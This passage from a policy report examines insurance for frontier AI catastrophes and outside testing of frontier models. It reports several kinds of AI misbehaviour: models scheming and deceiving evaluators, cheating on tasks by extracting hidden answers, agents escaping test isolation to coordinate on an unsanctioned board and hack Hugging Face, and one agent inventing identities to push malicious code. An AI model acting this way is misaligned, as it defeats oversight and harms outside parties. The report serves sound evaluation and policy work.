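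According to Trout and colleagues, two things limit the damage: each developer runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on a model keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps when a model stops working, but helps less when the model gives plausible wrong answers that nobody notices or when the same attack works against every developer's models. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, though none has yet caused a major loss.

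A new model can also raise everyone's risk even if it has no flaw. Mythos Preview's ability to find software weaknesses mattered even to businesses that had never used it, because an attacker with a similar model could target them.

### How large a loss insurers can bear

A maximum payout limits the insurer's loss, but the remaining cost falls on the developer and, if the developer runs out of money, on the victims.

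Trout and colleagues expect losses in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers, and they put the limit of private cover at about $50 billion. They place the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world, below that limit, with American losses in the tens of billions. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money, and the Covid-19 pandemic cost it about $20 trillion. An AI-assisted biological attack could also cause losses above the limit.

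The $50 billion line is a rule of thumb for one event across the whole market. Trout separately estimates that one company could buy at most $20 billion of cover.

Insurable losses must also be accidental, which generally means that the policyholder did not intend them. A developer could therefore in principle insure against a criminal's misuse of its model. But criminals choose their targets, and insurance may encourage them. Trout and colleagues cite scholars who found that ransomware insurance made ransomware more profitable. A developer that released a model after its own tests revealed a danger might also face a dispute over whether the resulting loss was accidental.

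### Why the premium would far exceed the average loss

Suppose an insurer offered to cover the whole $500 billion disaster, which has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The average loss would be $500 million a year, which a large developer could afford. But the insurer would need to have $500 billion available every year in case the disaster happened. If investors wanted 5% a year for putting that much money at risk, the cover would cost another $25 billion a year, or 50 times the average loss.

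Insurers normally reduce the cost of holding capital by using the same pool to back many unrelated risks. A hurricane in Florida and an earthquake in Japan are unlikely to happen in the same year, so one pool can cover both. An AI catastrophe is harder to combine with other risks because it could trigger claims under many kinds of policy while reducing the value of the insurer's investments.

The insurer could charge less by holding less capital. European rules would not necessarily stop it, since their 99.5% standard is based on a loss expected once in 200 years, and this disaster is expected once in 1,000. The policy would then be affordable, but the insurer might go bankrupt before paying the victims.

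### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

In October 2025 the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. The sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from a series of multibillion-dollar lawsuits. Even $300 million was only 0.5% of the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors, according to Semafor.

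Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover model providers. He said insurers could not afford a provider's mistake that became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

EconoFact reports that some AI companies considered self-insurance, which means setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Anthropic was already putting an unclear amount of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. The settlement counts as an ordinary commercial loss in this debate, but it was five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover.

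A year later, Anthropic disclosed that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). The disclosure appeared in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that no single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic incident (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). Insurers might also lack the expertise to cover such harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

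The filing also shows that smaller losses can exceed a developer's cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic's insurance did not pay the full copyright settlement and that its directors and officers (D&O) insurance was becoming more expensive. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Insurance policies normally have limits, so they cannot fully cover these promises.

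Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so Anthropic's warning is not an estimate of likely losses. Liberty's head of cyber insurance nevertheless called it "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). The article's summary describes Anthropic's potential risks as bigger than the insurance industry, which is stronger than Anthropic's wording.

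*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, over six times the $20 billion in coverage that Trout estimates insurers could offer it. But Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so victims of a future disaster could not count on the $131 billion still being there.

### Unavailable, too small or useless

People who call frontier AI "uninsurable" may mean that developers cannot buy cover, that they cannot buy enough of it, or that insurance is pointless if nobody survives to make a claim. These problems need different solutions.

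Developers can buy some cover, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies. But they may be unable to insure against particular harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, depending on what those policies exclude. Better tests and incident records could persuade insurers to cover more of these harms, at least up to modest limits.

Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry may not have the capacity to provide enough cover. Better tests would help an insurer set a price, but they would not give it another $450 billion, which would have to come from elsewhere.

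No amount of money would compensate anyone for human extinction. Anthropic mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing, and Nolan reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but argue that insuring smaller, related disasters may help prevent it. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and disrupts a payment network, causing $5 billion of damage before engineers stop it. An insurer covering such escapes would want the developer to improve its containment, which would also make a worse escape less likely. Like Weil's case for punitive damages, this argument fails if no smaller accident comes before the fatal one.

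### Where more money could come from

Some developers already pay losses from their own funds. Larger schemes have been proposed for frontier AI, including a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds, a special liability regime and a government backstop, but none appears to exist yet. Trout and colleagues present them as ideas to explore.

**Captive insurers.** A developer could pay premiums to a captive insurer that it owns, which would keep the money for claims and could buy further cover from other insurers. This would protect the money if the developer later spent everything else, but would not by itself increase the group's total funds. If Anthropic moved $20 billion of its $131 billion into a captive, the group would still have $131 billion. The captive's managers would also work for the company whose risks they were supposed to judge.

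Trout proposes that the industry insure itself through a mutual. If five members each contributed $2 billion a year and made no claims, the mutual would have $50 billion after five years but would need 50 years to reach $500 billion. Members could instead promise to contribute after a disaster, but each would then owe $100 billion toward a $500 billion loss when customers and investors might be abandoning the whole industry.

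The nuclear mutual also relies on ordinary insurers, and Trout and colleagues want an AI mutual to do the same, though they do not expect those insurers to provide most of the money. Because an AI mutual would have so few members, it would remain vulnerable to a weakness shared by several members' models. Its inspections and safety research might still make it worthwhile.

**Catastrophe bonds** raise money from investors outside the insurance industry. Suppose investors place $1 billion in a trust. If a specified disaster happens, the trust pays the money towards claims and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back, having earned unusually high interest.

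Some supporters hope the interest rate would reveal what investors know about the danger. If investors demanded an extra $30 million a year for risking $1 billion, they would presumably put the yearly chance of losing it below 3%, because part of the $30 million would be their reward for taking the risk. Trout and colleagues doubt that the price would be very informative, because investors know much less about the models than the developers do. Someone would still have to do a costly assessment.

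The trust must hold the full amount from the start, which makes this cover expensive. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. An AI bond would also need a clear trigger. Meteorologists can measure a hurricane's wind speed within hours, but investigators might need months to establish whether an AI model helped cause a power cut.

**A liability regime like nuclear power's**

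The US Price-Anderson Act arranges compensation for nuclear accidents in layers. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million. The nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion, with each operator paying its share after an accident. The Act caps what the industry owes and leaves any further compensation to Congress. Trout and colleagues write that this arrangement gave private insurers the confidence to enter the market and cover more of the risk than they otherwise would have.

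Trout and colleagues suggest several features for an AI law. Alongside strict liability for certain catastrophes, the law could require the rest of the industry to pay what the responsible developer could not, which would give each developer a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety. The law could also name one company that victims may sue, so that companies in a supply chain would not all need to insure against the same claim. Trout and colleagues also note that limiting punitive damages, the opposite of Weil's proposal, would make liability easier to insure.

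Insurance layers as large as those for nuclear power would cover less than 3% of a $500 billion disaster. Five developers sharing the $13 billion layer would owe $2.6 billion each. Anthropic could pay that, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt over an accident it had no part in. Victims would also need to identify the responsible company. A reactor accident happens at a known plant, whereas a cyberattacker can use several models and hide which ones.

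A government backstop is a promise, made in advance, to pay for losses above a set amount. The government can borrow or raise taxes after the disaster, so it does not need to keep $500 billion ready and can avoid most of the $25 billion yearly cost in the earlier example. It could charge developers the average loss above the first $13.5 billion, about $490 million a year. But that price is based on the 0.1% estimate. If the true chance were 1%, taxpayers would bear nine-tenths of the average loss above that amount.

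The United States has used a federal backstop for terrorism insurance. After the 2001 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded aircraft and halted major construction projects. The federal programme gave insurers the confidence to cover terrorism again. But Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. By contrast, the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest net revenue.

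An AI backstop could likewise make developers less careful. Trout and colleagues reply that developers already benefit from an unwritten backstop, because no government could credibly refuse to help after a national disaster. A formal agreement would let the government charge for this protection and require better security. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of models' ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, results that private evaluators could not produce.

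Developers might accept such conditions. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). But a government could make checks mandatory without promising to pay for a disaster.

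## Outside assessment of frontier models for catastrophic risk

Between 2024 and 2026, a few non-profit organisations, companies and government institutes tested frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for harmful behaviour, such as deceiving the people in charge of them. This work addressed risks that Larkfield's certificate, contracts and insurance do not cover, but it mostly depended on the developers' consent.

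### Who tests frontier models

METR, a Californian non-profit, studies what AI systems can do by themselves and whether their developers could lose control of them. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR did most of them in partnership with the developer, but it examined models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without their involvement. It accepts no payment for this work, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to models.

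Apollo Research, based in London, tests models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, that version schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it inside or outside the company. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version once it considered the problem largely fixed and decided that Apollo's objection no longer applied.

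The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. *Updates on AISI's work* records that the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment in late 2024. In July 2026 they together assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found it less skilled at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models.

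### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR often measures a model's "time horizon". It gives the model software tasks of different lengths, judged by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A long time horizon matters for catastrophic risk because a model that can work alone for days could do more damage before anyone stepped in.

METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem) and answers to a questionnaire.

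The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

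METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Part of the evidence for this outside assessment therefore came from the developer. Cheating also occurs outside METR's tests, and in July the AI Security Institute reported finding it in all of its evaluations of cyber ability.

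METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model, noticed incidents of misbehaviour and told METR about them, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. METR thinks an evaluator needs deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model that stops cheating has become more honest or just more careful.

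METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR understood that this review was only meant to protect secrets, and did not change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's verdict gave OpenAI no reason to delay the model, which it released in July.

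### One month inside four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined companies rather than a single model release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected making such a resilient deployment to become easier within months.

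None of the four companies could veto the report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements, but they kept other forms of influence. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could have left the pilot without METR telling the public. The companies could also remove non-public details, and METR flagged only the removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

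METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. Access affects METR much as fees affect a commercial auditor, because an evaluator that takes no money can still fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report.

That fear has not kept METR from criticising a developer in public. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating AI research, and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

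### Twelve break-ins in twelve attempts

The UK institute's best-known result came in December 2026, when it tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months designing, building and securing. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that an earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

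GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, though the result does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds.

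The result has limits. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and the range was smaller than most corporate networks. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that this amounted to a foothold inside the network, though without any login details. However, the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because solving the range doesn't show the upper limit of the models' abilities.

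Irregular, a commercial evaluator, found a similar but less complete improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety report on 17 November. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its own risk framework, and the institute's results supported that rating. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that after the institute's test it launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cyber requests and extra vetting for customers who wanted fewer restrictions. That statement does not establish that the test caused the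 changes. The model still went on sale, and the public learned of the institute's findings two weeks later.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

These assessments differed so much in depth that readers can infer little about any of them from the word "independent". In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes stricter audits, according to Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal.

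*Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI published at the same time with co-authors from dozens of organisations, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels give the auditor more access and rely less on trust.

| Level | What an auditor could conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | How a particular system behaves, relying heavily on the company's own information | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
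| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, relying less on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The same, with fewer assumptions, but still without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters to the findings | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that it holds back any model too skilled at cyberattacks. At AAL-1 an auditor could test the model the developer supplied. At AAL-2 the auditor could also read the records of past release decisions and interview the staff who made them. The auditor would need AAL-4 to be confident that no stronger, untested model was running in one of the developer's data centres. That might require checking records of how the developer uses its computing power, which the proposal includes among the evidence auditors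 should see.

The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the security of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine models that a developer uses only internally, which product certificates can miss. They would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. Their findings would expire automatically when an important assumption stopped being true, for example because the developer changed the model.

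METR's study of the four developers began a month after the proposal appeared. It examined whole companies and drew on private information, as AAL-2 would require. But the companies could leave quietly, and METR relied on what they chose to share, so the study was closer to AAL-1. METR's website lists another exercise, from August to October 2026.

Staff of METR, Apollo and AIUC helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all three organisations could gain from wider demand for audits. To prevent a rush of lenient auditors, the paper proposes an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US body that supervises company auditors. Its summary gives less detail on where to find enough qualified people, many of whom already work for frontier developers.

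### What European, Californian and federal rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest in requiring outside review. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to evaluate their most capable models for four severe risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they searched early and failed to find anyone suitable.

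Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still evaluate its most capable models under the AI Act, but the Act does not require outside evaluators.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they manage such risks, including how they use third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by disclosing that.

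The June 2026 US order added a formal but voluntary route for the government to test models before release. The joint tests of 2024 had already shown that such access was possible. The order's framework was still unpublished in the autumn, so outsiders could not compare its methods with those of the UK institute, which published its number of runs, costs and mistakes.

None of these rules gives an outside evaluator the power to stop a release. European regulators can restrict a model under the AI Act, but an evaluator working under the code only supplies evidence.

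### Who asked for the tests

No insurer or ordinary customer commissioned the assessments described here. METR chose its own subjects but needed the companies' agreement. Apollo tested Claude Opus 4 as part of Anthropic's release process, and the British government runs the institute behind Zero Energy. Irregular is a private company, but private assessments can still result from a developer's safety policy rather than a buyer's demand.

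The Pentagon's testing of each new Claude model comes closest to pressure from a buyer, and it served the Pentagon's own need for a secure and reliable product. AIUC-1 also creates a little indirect demand for test results on weapons and cyberattacks, but developers can produce them without hiring an outsider.

Insurers could test frontier developers with the performance tests that Trout and colleagues recommend, and make cover depend on the results. METR can't apply that kind of pressure. But an insurer that covers only a small fraction of the losses from a catastrophe has correspondingly little incentive to look for catastrophic risks.

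### Agents that left their test environments

The 2026 incidents strained all of these arrangements because the danger arose during testing, before any customer was involved. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into Hugging Face. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to do what no single agent could have done.

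For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI. They found that the agents had coordinated the hack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. METR's study of the four developers, which ended about four months before OpenAI's disclosure, had concluded that agents could plausibly start small operations without permission. That conclusion looks well judged in hindsight, but METR had no power to make OpenAI change its test environments.

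The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, the earliest in April. In each, a Claude model reached an outside organisation's live systems. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment. It had misunderstood an arrangement with Irregular, its outside evaluation partner, and the test systems were connected to the internet.

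The AI Security Institute, a government tester, also disclosed an incident from an exercise of 122 runs with seven models. DataCentreNews UK reports that the institute found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs, and attributed 17 of those actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. One agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

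Outside assessment therefore carries its own risk. To find out whether a model can attack a network, assessors have to let it try, often with its safeguards off. Better access makes the test more informative but also makes a mistake in the setup more dangerous. The institute has since changed how it secures its evaluations, and it acknowledged in its October update that more work remains.

### What an ISO audit could have caught

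Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and OpenAI claims coverage under the standard. Public descriptions of their certification do not show that an auditor examined the environments where they test unreleased models.

The standard could have helped if Anthropic's auditor had looked there, because it has a control on dividing responsibilities between a company and its partners. An auditor could have asked whether Anthropic or Irregular was responsible for disconnecting the test systems from the internet, and who had confirmed it. Management-system standards are designed to prevent ordinary failures such as a misunderstanding between two organisations.

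Sampling past test runs would have helped much less. An auditor who picked 200 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of including any of the three incidents. OpenAI's case would have been even harder to detect, because a document saying that the agents were isolated from one another would have looked correct, and someone had to attack the isolation to learn that it could fail.

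A certifier can investigate at short notice after a serious incident. Otherwise, its first routine visit to Anthropic after the summer's disclosures would be around January 2027, two years after the company announced its certificate. If the certifier then narrowed the certificate's scope, customers might not notice, because the announcement did not state the scope.

Changes to insurance and contracts would be even harder to see, since both are usually private. Verisk had confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, so that work did not begin as a response to it. The courts may produce a more public response, since a tracker kept by the website Bot Mutiny includes a lawsuit over Hugging Face.

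### Europe's response

The firmest public response came from the European Commission. In October 2026, its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the security, external evaluation and monitoring of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was looking into an earlier case, in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly ignored instructions and taken control of a German website in May. OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report.

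According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, a power over developers that METR, AVERI and the certifiers lack.

The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, a developer could face heavier legal duties for a model it sells than for a more dangerous one it is still testing.
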